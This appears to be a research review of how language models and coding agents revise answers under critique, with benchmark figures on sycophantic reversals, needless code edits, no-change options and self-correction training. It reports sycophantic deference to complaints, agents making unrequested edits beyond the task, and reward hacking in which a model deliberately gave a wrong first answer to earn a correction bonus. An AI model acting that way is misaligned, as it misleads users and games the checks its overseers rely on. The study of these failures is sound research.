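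After one round, GPT-4o had changed 11.3% of its right answers, o1-preview 13.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 58.8%. Llama also corrected about two thirds of its wrong answers (estimated from the accuracies), so it changed most of its answers whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4o was more selective and corrected roughly 29% of its errors, but its accuracy still fell by 4.9 points because it had started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

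The wording of the instruction probably accounts for some of Llama's losses. Its accuracy fell by 20.4 points here, but by 1.0 point in the other Zhang's main BoolQ run, where the default instruction was to keep the answer unless the question contradicted it. The setups differed in other ways (the initial accuracies were 69.6% and 83.9%), so this isn't a controlled comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated which answer the Llama models favoured at each layer. In Llama-3-8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." produced very similar patterns. This fits the idea that the model treats the question as a denial, though the evidence would be stronger if they had also shown that a prompt such as "You are right." produces a different pattern.

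In another test, researchers removed parts of the conversation and measured how the probability of the final answer changed. When a model overturned a right answer, the request to revise was most often the most influential part. When it kept a right answer, the first answer was never the most influential part. So even a model that keeps its answer may be working the question out again rather than relying on its first answer. Repeating the question at the end of the prompt, after the request to revise, reduced how often models overturned right answers.

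### Unneeded edits by coding agents

A model can also change a working program without breaking it. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches (sets of code changes) by agents running on 18 models. They split each patch into blocks, undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

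On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python coding tasks, an average of 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. In further checks, 89% of these unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on inputs close to those in the task.

The agents wrote only 11% of the unneeded code blocks while revising the fix, compared with 83% while building or refining it and about 4% while debugging. Code from revisions was only slightly more likely to be unneeded than code from the first fix (29% compared with 25%). However, these agents were mostly revising on their own initiative, so the result is weak evidence about what happens after a user complains.

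It isn't clear that agents over-edit more than people do. Judged by the task tests, agents' patches contained slightly less unneeded code than developers' patches for the same problems. When Goel and colleagues added checks of the program's behaviour, the agents' patches contained more unneeded code, by 4.5 percentage points. The agents' patches were also much longer, but most of the extra edits on this benchmark were tests and documentation.

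The models were not good at finding unneeded code in their own patches. When asked to justify every change and drop those they couldn't, they removed only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they dropped was needed. The study included only patches that passed the tests, so it can't be used to estimate how often an unneeded edit breaks working code.

### Deference, low confidence or training?

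There are three common explanations for why models change right answers. A model may defer to the user, treating a request for revision as a sign that the answer is wrong. It may never have been confident in the answer. Or it may have learned from training that such a request always calls for a change.

Low confidence can't fully explain why models change right answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 started with the same 927 right answers, and the same confidence in them, before each set of prompts. It then lost 149 of them under one wording and 11 under another. Low confidence probably does affect which answers change.

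*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) offers the best evidence for separating a model's initial doubt from doubt created by a complaint. Five Gemini models judged whether a code patch met each of its requirements, then received a complaint that named no failing case. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. The models responded as if the complaint helped them find errors, even though it didn't.

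Bui then had the models write down their main claims, evidence and confidence, either before or after reading the complaint. The models reviewed 20 reports and calculations, of which 15 were sound and 5 flawed, for a total of 100 trials:

| Procedure | Sound work spoiled | Flawed work fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
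| Record written before the complaint | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

Much of the models' doubt about sound work seems to have come from the complaint. If they had doubted the work from the start, the early record would have contained those doubts and given little protection. But the record came with a rule to keep well-supported claims when a complaint is vague, and in the patch reviews neither the record nor the rule worked alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model permission to keep its work. Simply telling models to be stubborn was a poor substitute, because they then also rejected valid hints.

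Deferring to a user can mean leaving a bad edit in place. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a user edits the code while the agent is working. For three of the models, more than 70% of the failures that the researchers examined involved keeping the user's conflicting edit. A general tendency to edit would instead lead agents to change it. But agents also make needless edits when nobody has criticized their work. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), they modified already-fixed code in 35% to 65% of cases. The bug report may itself act as a request to change something, but deference to criticism can't explain those edits or the surplus code in Goel and colleagues' first fixes.

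Agents can also act on a complaint without undoing correct work. In one of Bui's coding tests, Gemini 3.6 Flash made unnecessary edits after 64% of mistaken complaints but didn't break any of the disputed requirements.

An experiment directly supports the training explanation. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on examples that always began with a wrong answer and ended with the right one. On BoolQ, the resulting model had learned to give the opposite answer, so it corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of its right ones. On MMLU, it kept 5.1% of its right answers. With the same kind of training, it kept 80.5% on GSM8K, probably because a maths problem doesn't offer an alternative answer to switch to.

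This shows that one-sided training is enough to create the habit, but not that commercial models acquired it that way. The habit seems fairly easy to change. Zhang and colleagues reduced the failures by fine-tuning on fewer than ten examples. Yang and colleagues mixed in training examples where a right answer stayed the same. Their model then kept 83.7% of its right answers on BoolQ and corrected 57.8% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%. Results on BoolQ were best when about 40% of the training examples called for no change.

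## What happens to measured improvement when "no change needed" is an allowed answer?

Retraining can teach a model to keep good answers, but it is easier to change the instructions so that a review can end in KEEP, "no errors found" or an empty patch. With this no-change option, a loop can fix fewer errors and still end up more accurate, because it also breaks fewer correct answers. Whether the option seems to help therefore depends on whether a paper reports errors fixed or final accuracy.

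### The critic, the reviser and the grader

Three parts of a loop can have the option, and giving it to one doesn't give it to the others.

A critic has a no-change option if it is allowed to report that nothing is wrong. Stav and colleagues used such a critic on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. They prompted it to reply "No errors found." if the reasoning was sound and the answer correct. But they then prompted the reviser to "write a new, correct solution" in every case, and to "maintain the original logic" if the critic had found no errors. An answer could therefore pass the review and still go wrong when the model rewrote it.

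On the multiple-choice puzzles, the corruption rates (calculated from the reported counts) ranged from 3.5% for Gemini Pro to 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the critic's prompt asked for flaws and didn't mention that there might be none. The rates there ranged from 27% to 77%, and every model corrupted a larger share of its right answers than it had on the puzzles. The missing option may not be the cause, because the exam is also far harder. Four of the five models got fewer than one question in five right, some presumably by luck, and lucky guesses are easy to overturn. Haiku's 77% is also based on only 22 right answers, 17 of which it corrupted.

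A no-change option is only as reliable as the critic's judgment of which answers are right. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), each model checked its own answers to decide whether to revise them. The models couldn't reliably recognize their right answers, and over several rounds they spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Repetition makes this worse because a right answer goes to revision if the check wrongly rejects it even once.

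A reviser has a no-change option if it can complete its task by keeping the original answer. In Stav and colleagues' word games, it could reply ACCEPT instead of proposing a different move. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 2.1% of its guesses in Hangman and 30.3% in Wordle, but it replaced nearly all its clues in Codenames. ACCEPT was available in all three games, so offering the option doesn't ensure that a model will use it.

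Some prompts also tell the reviser when to leave an answer unchanged. An early example is If-or-Else prompting, which Li, Chen and colleagues (not the Li who compared GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek) proposed in *Confidence Matters* (2024). It tells the model to keep its answer if it is confident and to update it otherwise. Stav and colleagues cite that paper as a sign that self-correction may help when it depends on the model's confidence. Such a rule can work only as well as confidence predicts correctness, because a model that follows it keeps any wrong answer it is confident about.

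A grader has a no-change option if it can call two versions a tie. An answer key produces ties automatically, because an answer that was right before and after revision counts as neither a gain nor a loss. The option matters for essays and other open-ended text, where a grader that must pick a winner will do so even when two drafts are equally good.

### Fewer fixes, higher accuracy

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. One loop forces it to revise every answer. Another uses the same first answers but lets the model keep any that it thinks need no change. The numbers are invented:

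| | Forced revision | With a no-change option |
|---|---|---|
| Answers edited | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 60 | 40 |
| Right answers broken | 80 | 8 |
| Correction rate | 30% | 20% |
| Corruption rate | 10% | 1% |
| Fixes per edit | 6% | 40% |
| Net change (answers) | −20 | +32 |
| Final accuracy | 78.0% | 83.2% |

All of these could appear in a paper as an "improvement rate". A researcher who retests only the wrong answers will see the correction rate drop by a third and conclude that the no-change option does harm. An oracle stopping rule would also make the option look harmful. The rule protects right answers in both loops, so forced revision would gain 60 answers and the loop with the option only 40.

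Fixes per edit, by contrast, overstates improvement. It rises nearly sevenfold here, but a model could score 100% by fixing one easy error and leaving the other 199 uncorrected.

Net change is the best single number for most purposes, though it treats a fix and a break as equally important. In this example, forced revision makes 20 more fixes and 72 more breaks, so it is better only if a fix is worth more than 3.6 times as much as a break. Zhang includes a weight for the relative importance of fixes and breaks in a formula for comparing revision policies, but sets it to one in all the reported results.

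*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (Prajapati and Mohite, 2026) found a more extreme version of the pattern in a real model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 156 of the 164 HumanEval problems, then reviewed its solutions under different prompts. One prompt told it always to present the final function in a code block, while another did not require a rewrite.

| | Fixed (of 8) | Broken (of 156) | Final accuracy |
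|---|---|---|---|
| Forced rewrite | 4 | 51 | 66.5% |
| No demand for a rewrite | 2 | 0 | 96.3% |

With only eight errors to fix, the difference between four fixes and two means very little. The difference between 51 breaks and none is far too large to be chance, but Prajapati and Mohite don't report how many of the 51 failed because of the reply's format rather than the code.

This is close to a direct test of the no-change option, since the first answers and the number of reviews were the same. But the paper doesn't print the wording of the milder prompt, so that prompt may have removed the pressure to rewrite without naming "no change" as an outcome. A third prompt did name that outcome, telling the model to reply CORRECT unless it found a concrete bug. But the researchers combined it with a gate that skipped the review for 163 of the 164 solutions, so the prompt could have affected only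 one.

The same team used a similar forced prompt on 500 GSM8K problems, asking the model to check for errors and always give a final answer. The model fixed five answers and broke one. Its second replies averaged 39 tokens (word fragments), compared with 807 for code. Reproducing a whole function gives a model many more chances to make a mistake than repeating a number does. The no-change option should therefore matter most where keeping an answer would otherwise mean reproducing it in full.

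### Bugs that someone has already fixed

In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues built FixedBench, a benchmark on which the correct response is always to leave the code alone. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each, and then gave an agent the original bug report as though the bug were still there. This happens in ordinary software work, where a report may be a duplicate or describe a bug that a colleague has since fixed.

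Gloaguen and colleagues counted a run as a correct abstention if the agent didn't change any working code, even if it added tests, comments or documentation. When given only the bug report as a prompt, five models made unneeded edits in 35% to 65% of cases. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each running in its developer's agent software. All five came out before May 2026, so current agents may behave differently.

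The researchers then varied the prompt for two of the models. These are the rates of correct abstention, with 95% margins of between 4 and 7 points:

| Added to the bug report | GPT-5.4 mini | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the codebase to address the task | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 88.5% | 80.5% |

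Telling an agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to how often Sonnet abstained and made GPT-5.4 mini abstain less often than it did with the bare report, although an agent that tries to trigger the error and can't has good evidence that there is nothing to repair. Adding the no-change option to the same instruction raised GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate by 41 points and Sonnet's by 15.

Both prompts ask the agent to reproduce the bug, fix it and check the result. The only difference is that one adds the sentence "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes" after the instruction to reproduce the bug, and the word "Otherwise" before the instruction to fix it. Most comparisons of prompts change many things at once, as when "find problems" becomes "verify whether this answer is appropriate". The tasks and models here are also the same, and the agents can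 run the code, so they don't have to rely on their own opinion of it.

The sentence turns an unconditional order to fix the bug into a conditional one, and it specifies what the agent should do when the condition fails. A weaker version that only grants permission, such as "you may leave the code unchanged", might have a smaller effect.

Sonnet's action logs support the idea that the wording changed what it did with the evidence more than whether it noticed the evidence. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label what happened in each run. Sonnet recognized that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs when told only to reproduce it, and in 81.0% when given the no-change option. Without the option, it abstained in only 65.5% of runs, so in at least 14% of runs it recognized that the bug was gone and edited the code anyway. GPT-5.4's labels had 80.5% precision and 75.0% recall against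 human labels on 50 runs, but labeling errors should affect both prompts similarly.

When Sonnet was given only the bug report, 87% of its unsuccessful runs included a fix for a similar problem that nobody had reported, and nearly half included an edit that didn't change what the code did. Gloaguen and colleagues don't report how often the unneeded edits broke something, so corruption rates can't be calculated from the abstention rates.

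When the repository already contained a test showing that the bug was fixed, GPT-5.4 mini's abstention rate under the bare report rose from 60.5% to 70.0%, a smaller increase than the extra sentence produced. In a harder setting, where the agent had no project history and had to set up the software itself, GPT-5.4 mini still abstained in 85.0% of runs when given the option. Setting the model to think for longer had no significant effect.

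An option that stops agents from editing could also stop them from fixing real bugs. On the original, unfixed versions of the tasks, adding the option to the "reproduce" prompt changed GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 67.5% to 65.5% and Sonnet's from 71.5% to 72.5%, both well within the margin of error. Even if GPT-5.4 mini's two-point loss is real, the option would pay for itself once about 1 in 20 bug reports was out of date, provided that a needless edit counts as a failure just as an unfixed bug does:

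```
41 × s > 2 × (1 - s)
s > 2/43 = 4.7%        (s = share of reports that are out of date)
```

The calculation leaves out code with a faulty partial fix, which agents were more likely to leave broken when they had the option.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran a smaller test of the same kind on ten SWE-bench Verified tasks with the fix already applied. Four models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) attempted each task five times. They submitted a needless patch in 60% to 90% of runs. GPT-5 submitted an empty patch in 40% of its runs, the highest rate of the four.

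GPT-5 was at least somewhat selective. In the main experiment, on 50 tasks with real bugs, it submitted a patch in all 250 runs, so it left the code alone only when the bug was already gone. But the test with already-fixed bugs had only ten tasks, each run five times, so a few unusual tasks could shift these percentages a lot. Mehta also used the same prompt throughout, so the test measures how often agents edit needlessly, not how an explicit no-change option would affect that.

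### What counts as no change

Mehta's rates of needless edits look higher than those on FixedBench, but Mehta counted any non-empty patch as a needless action, while FixedBench excluded new tests and comments. On FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69% of the runs in which it correctly abstained. Counting those tests as changes would cut its abstention rate from 65% to about 20%. A new test for a fixed bug is often welcome, so FixedBench's rule seems more sensible for maintenance work, though a team that wants no unrequested changes might prefer Mehta's.

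Even for short answers, a script has to turn the model's KEEP or CHANGE reply into a final answer. For some of the GSM8K runs, Zhang told the model that its previous answer was the default. The model was to reply CHANGE with a corrected answer if it found a concrete contradiction, and KEEP with the previous answer if it didn't. Zhang scored the replies in two ways. One followed the model's decision, so KEEP restored the first answer. The other ignored the decision and scored whatever new answer the script could extract from the reply.

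| Model | First answer | Following KEEP or CHANGE | Scoring the extracted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 47.5% | 48.6% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 37.1% | 0.0% |

Olmo chose KEEP 1,225 times. When KEEP is scored as leaving the original answer in place, review raised Olmo's accuracy by about one point. When the text of the reply is scored instead, accuracy appears to fall by more than 20 points. The second rule ignores the model's choice, so a loop that uses it doesn't really offer a no-change option. The two columns use slightly different sets of replies, but that can't explain a gap this large.

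A script can also make a model look better at preserving right answers than it is. The smaller OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 right answers before and after review, with no corrections and no corruptions. But it gave an explicit KEEP for only 869 of the 1,319 problems, and the script kept another 432 first answers by default. Some of the perfect preservation may therefore be due to the script's default rather than the model's decisions. Papers that report a low corruption rate under such a protocol should also report the number of explicit KEEP decisions.

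### Loops with several rounds

A small corruption rate does more damage when a loop repeats. Liu and Meng tested a "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check an answer before revising it. Without this prompt, GPT-4o-mini changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones and lost 6.2 points of accuracy. With it, the corruption rate fell to zero and accuracy rose by 0.2 points.

Those figures can't describe one round. If a model spoils 2% of its right answers, it loses at most two points, even if all its answers were right to begin with. In a version of the paper titled *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, the equations define the corruption rate per round. If it stays at 2% and the model never fixes anything, the loss after *k* rounds from an initial accuracy *p* is:

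```
loss = p × (1 - 0.98^k)
```

With *p* at its maximum of 100%, this gives losses of 2.0, 4.0, 5.9 and 7.8 points after one, two, three and four rounds. A 6.2-point loss therefore needs at least four rounds, and four are enough only if the model starts with about 80% accuracy or more. Any corrections would increase the number of rounds needed. If the 2% is a rounded figure and the true rate was nearer 2.4%, three rounds could be enough. The 6.2 points are therefore an accumulated loss, and it would be misleading to compare them with the one-round losses that Zhang and others report.

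No right answers were spoiled, so the 0.2-point gain came entirely from corrections, and there were hardly any. The prompt turned a harmful loop into one that did almost nothing but still required several extra calls to the model. For GPT-4o-mini on these tasks, skipping the review would have been nearly as accurate and much cheaper. Liu and Meng similarly think that prompts can prevent damage but that real gains probably require training a model to be better at correction.

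Their result is good evidence that changing the prompt can stop models from spoiling answers, since they compared the same questions under both prompts and the difference was much too large to be chance. It is weaker evidence about the no-change option, because a prompt that tells the model to check first may help by making it check more carefully, by letting it keep its answer, or both. The models that already spoiled very few answers barely changed, as expected under either explanation.

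Text under repeated revision can stop changing even without an explicit no-change option. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. Every round used the same prompt, which asked for better clarity, coherence and concision and told the model to return only the revised abstract. The prompt, as described, doesn't mention leaving the text alone. With randomness at its minimum, the model eventually returned every abstract exactly as it had received it that round, after 2.6 rounds on average.

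Asking for a revised text therefore puts less pressure on a model to make changes than it seems to, at least for this model and for abstracts that had already passed peer review. But the model often resumed editing after returning a draft unchanged. At the default level of randomness, it returned 94% of the abstracts unchanged at least once in the ten rounds, yet it still edited 44% of them in the last round. Those late edits were tiny, changing about half a percent of the characters on average across all 50 abstracts.

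No published experiment appears to have compared multi-round text loops that differ only in whether they offer a no-change option. It is therefore unknown whether an explicit KEEP would have ended the late edits to these abstracts, or whether it would also have stopped the model before it made the larger changes of the early rounds.

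## Does a no-change option improve the model's judgement or only make it edit less?

A no-change option can reduce harmful edits either by helping the model tell which answers need changing or by making it change fewer answers of every kind. The corruption rate falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, separates the two. It treats a model as weighing the evidence that something is wrong and making an edit once that evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the evidence separates faulty work from sound work. The threshold, or criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence it takes to trigger an edit. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used the standard formulas to study when models decide to act:

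```
d' = z(H) - z(F)
c  = -(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H = share of faulty items that the model edits
F = share of sound items that the model edits
```

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of zero means the model edits faulty work as often as sound work. A higher *c* means the model is more reluctant to edit.

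Suppose a model edits 84% of faulty answers and 50% of sound ones, which gives a d' of 1 and a *c* of −0.5. A new instruction lowers those rates to 50% and 16%, which leaves d' at 1 but raises *c* to 0.5. If nine answers in ten are sound, the model now correctly decides whether to edit 81% of the time, up from 53%, even though it is no better at telling sound answers from faulty ones.

Dong and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They changed the internal activations of four open models to make them more likely to act, then trained each model to imitate its altered copy. This moved the threshold but didn't significantly change sensitivity. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had acted too rarely, and mostly fell or barely changed where it had already acted too often. Training on labelled examples did raise sensitivity, along with accuracy on held-out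 questions of the same kind, but that gain didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

Changes to a prompt seem to mainly affect the threshold. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". Reversing the order of the answer options also had a larger average effect on the threshold (0.78) than on d' (0.16).

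Wording can also change sensitivity, though, even when the shares of right and wrong answers that the model changes rise by similar numbers of percentage points. In the CommonsenseQA test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 changed 1.2% of its right answers and 9.9% of its wrong ones under the "verify" prompts, for a d' of 0.97. The "find problems" prompts added about 15 points to both shares, but d' fell to 0.33. The harsher wording multiplied the changes to right answers by about 14 and the changes to wrong answers by less than 3. So GPT-3.5 was more selective under the milder prompts, if the bell-curve assumption roughly holds for such small shares.

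### Partly fixed bugs

To apply these formulas to a no-change option, an experiment has to include work that still needs an edit but might look finished. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* includes 150 such tasks. The researchers had a weak model, GPT-5 nano, try to fix each bug, kept the patches that failed the tests, and applied them to the code. They then gave an agent the original bug report, so leaving the code unchanged is over-abstention.

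The table compares the bare bug report with the prompt that added the no-change option:

| Agent and prompt | Edited fixed code | Edited partly fixed code | d' | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 35.0% | 29.3% | −0.16 | 0.47 |
| Sonnet 4.6, with the option | 19.5% | 18.7% | −0.03 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 39.5% | 22.7% | −0.48 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, with the option | 11.5% | 6.4% | −0.32 | 1.36 |

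(The paper's text gives 23.7% rather than 22.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, which would change d' by only 0.03.)

The thresholds rose by 0.41 and 0.85, well beyond their 95% margins of about 0.2. The d' values rose by 0.13 and 0.16, but their margins are roughly 0.4 and 0.5, so the data are consistent with no improvement in sensitivity. Deleting 71% of GPT-5.4 mini's edits at random would have had almost the same effect as the no-change option, leaving edits to 11.5% of the fixed code and 6.6% of the partly fixed code. Sonnet did slightly better than random deletion would have, editing 18.7% of the partly fixed code rather than 16.3%.

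The negative d' values don't mean that the agents were worse than chance at spotting bugs, because the two sets of tasks differ. The partly fixed tasks come from bugs that a weak model had already failed to fix. Even on the original versions of those tasks, without the faulty patch, Sonnet repaired only 27.3% of the bugs, compared with 72.0% in the main set. Many edits to fixed code also addressed similar, unreported problems, so an edit doesn't always mean that the agent thought the reported bug was still there. The shift between prompts is more trustworthy than the d' values, since each column uses the same tasks throughout.

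It is also unclear how much of the shift comes from the option itself, because the prompt that offered it also told agents to reproduce the bug, and the researchers didn't test that instruction separately on partly fixed code. On fixed code, the share of runs in which Sonnet reproduced the issue before editing rose from 42.5% to 81.5%, and the share in which it recognized that the bug was gone rose from 68.0% to 81.0%. On partly fixed code, trying to reproduce the bug could mislead an agent. If a patch handles the example in the bug report but fails on other inputs, an agent that tries only the example will conclude that the bug is gone and, as instructed, stop.

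The strongest evidence that the option does more than raise the threshold for editing is that it didn't reduce repairs of untouched bugs. But a higher threshold could easily reduce repairs by too little for that test to detect. The paper doesn't report how often agents edited untouched code. If they did so 99.5% of the time without the option, a threshold shift large enough to explain GPT-5.4 mini's results on fixed code would lower that rate to about 95%, assuming sensitivity stayed the same. Roughly two thirds of the model's attempts succeed, so its repair rate would fall by about three points, well within the margin of error of nearly seven points.

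Even if the option only raises the model's threshold for editing, it can be worth using. Most edits to partly fixed code failed anyway, so the share of these bugs that the agents repaired fell only from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini. Against that loss of 2.7 percentage points, Sonnet's rate of needless edits to fully fixed code fell by 15.5 points. If a needless edit is as bad as a missed repair, the option does more good than harm for Sonnet unless partly fixed bugs are reported nearly six times as often as fully fixed ones. A missed repair is probably worse, particularly if someone closes the report because the agent found nothing to do.

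### Flawed work that looks finished

Agents also leave flawed work alone when they aren't offered a no-change option. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent agents the same tasks both from the original code or machine and from the state left by an earlier agent that had submitted its work as complete, although hidden tests still failed. Because the tasks and tests were identical, this comparison avoids the mismatch in FixedBench.

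Every agent did worse when it inherited the flawed work. On the coding tasks, success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 points. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, even though the agents passed 73% to 88% of those tests when they began from the original code. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash inspected the inherited changes, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and submitted without changing a file. That left 11 hidden tests failing, all of which it had passed when it started from the original code.

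Poor sensitivity seems to explain much of this pattern, although Li and colleagues' name for it, acceptance bias, suggests a high threshold for editing. The agents looked at the earlier work in every run. In samples of 30 failed runs per agent, three of the agents each named the defect and tried to repair it in at most two runs. GPT-6-Sol did so in 11, and it had the highest success rate on inherited work. Making an agent more willing to edit won't by itself let it repair a defect it hasn't noticed, and would probably lead to more needless changes elsewhere.

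### When the script keeps the answer

A loop can look stable even if the model hasn't judged anything well. In Zhang's audit, for example, OLMo-3-7B changed none of its right answers on GSM8K to wrong ones, but the script kept about a third of all the model's answers by default.

The model corrupted none of its correct answers, but it also fixed none of its 786 wrong ones. A script that never called the model again would have scored the same. Sensitivity can't be calculated here, because *z* has no finite value at 0%. The data show only an extremely high threshold for changing an answer, and part of that threshold comes from the script.

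Qwen2.5-32B chose KEEP 586 times and made 69 valid changes. Zhang classed the other 664 replies as failed changes. Accuracy barely changed, so the script must have kept the first answer in most of the failed cases.

The model scored 0.0% on its extracted answers because of the format of its replies, and Zhang warns against reading that score as a failure of reasoning. The 37.1% it scored under the KEEP-or-CHANGE rule is an equally poor measure of its restraint, because in half of its replies the model tried to make a change that the script couldn't use. A small fix to the prompt or the script might turn these attempts into real changes, and nobody knows whether those would raise or lower the score.

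### Gates

With a gate, the model that wrote the answer no longer decides whether to revise it. Zhang trained small classifiers to make that decision using only information from the first reply, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. Each classifier has to predict whether the model can fix an error as well as whether there is one.

A gate has to beat two simple policies, always keeping the first answer and always revising it:

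```
gain over always keeping  = fixes allowed - breaks allowed
gain over always revising = breaks blocked - fixes blocked
```

(Both are counts, to be divided by the number of questions.)

On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B started at 80.8% and fell to 72.3% when it revised every answer. With the gate, it reached 86.0%. The gate let through 276 revisions that corrected a wrong answer and 106 that made a right answer wrong, a net gain of 170 answers out of 3,270. The gate did better than either keeping every answer or revising every answer, so in this case the first replies did contain information about which revisions would help.

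On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy by 27.6 points, from 56.1% to 83.7%. With the gate, accuracy stayed at 56.1%. The gate would still look safe if a report counted only how many correct answers became wrong.

Zhang's full gates beat both policies in 19 of 25 runs on BoolQ, but only 5 of 28 on GSM8K and 5 of 25 on Corr2Cause. Simple rules that checked only whether the first reply had a readable, properly formatted answer did about as well on average, although those comparisons cover different sets of runs. Some gates may therefore be detecting formatting faults more than reasoning errors.

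All of these results are exploratory. Zhang couldn't confirm for every run that the questions used to build a gate were separate from those used to test it. Any overlap would make the gates look better than they would on new questions.

### How training can collapse into making no edits

Training can raise a model's threshold for making changes so high that it stops correcting anything. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. When they fine-tuned it on pairs of wrong answers and corrections, revision raised accuracy from 52.4% to 54.2%. They then added examples in which a right answer stayed right, to discourage harmful changes. The new model scored 55.0% both before and after revision, and it neither fixed any wrong answers nor spoiled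 any right ones. The same remedy had worked for Yang and colleagues on BoolQ, so its effect seems to depend on the task and the mix of training examples.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, had a similar problem. A model can earn the reward for a right second answer by learning to correct its errors, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it, and both strategies can score equally well on the training problems. The first and second answers both improved during training, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon mostly stopped changing its answer.

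Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. That leaves plenty of errors to practise on. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the total, leaving aside penalties for drifting from the original model, is:

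```
total reward = r_1 + r_2 + α(r_2 - r_1)
```

| First answer → second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 + α |
| Right → wrong | 1 | 1 − α |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |

Without the bonus, spoiling a right answer pays as much as fixing a wrong one. The bonus separates them.

On MATH, revision raised the trained model's accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Training lowered the corruption rate from 30% to 2.3% and raised the correction rate from about 10% to 14.5%. A higher threshold for editing would normally lower both rates by itself, so this is good evidence that the model got better at revising. It isn't conclusive, because the trained model also made different errors in its first answers. The gain from revision shrank from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first training stage and to 2.6 without the bonus.

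But when α is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a model gets more reward for going from wrong to right than for being right twice, so it could gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. Their model's first answers improved, so it doesn't seem to have done this. In *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026), where the model gives both answers in a single reply, a reward of this kind did lead to this behaviour. After about 200 training steps, the model reasoned its way to the right answer, stated a wrong one, and then "corrected" it.

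Later methods train the model to decide whether to revise. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that is highest when the model corrects a wrong answer, lowest when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero when it leaves its answer alone. The reward also penalizes needless revisions. In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model checks its answer and revises only if the check finds an error. On MATH problems, training raised the share of right answers that Qwen2.5-7B accepted from 58% to 94%, and the share of wrong answers it flagged from 14% to 76%. Both starting figures are so low that many of the early checks probably contained no usable verdict, so some of the improvement may be in formatting. After training, revision raised accuracy from 80.3% to 82.3%.

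Jiang and colleagues also tried forcing a revision every time, and their model collapsed into repeating its first answer. When they instead let rewards for the second answer influence the training of the check, the model called every answer wrong, because doing so always got it another attempt. It therefore caught every error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Their own version of SCoRe, built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reached a final accuracy of 63.9%, no better than the 64.0% from plain two-answer training, so SCoRe's advantage may not extend to small models.

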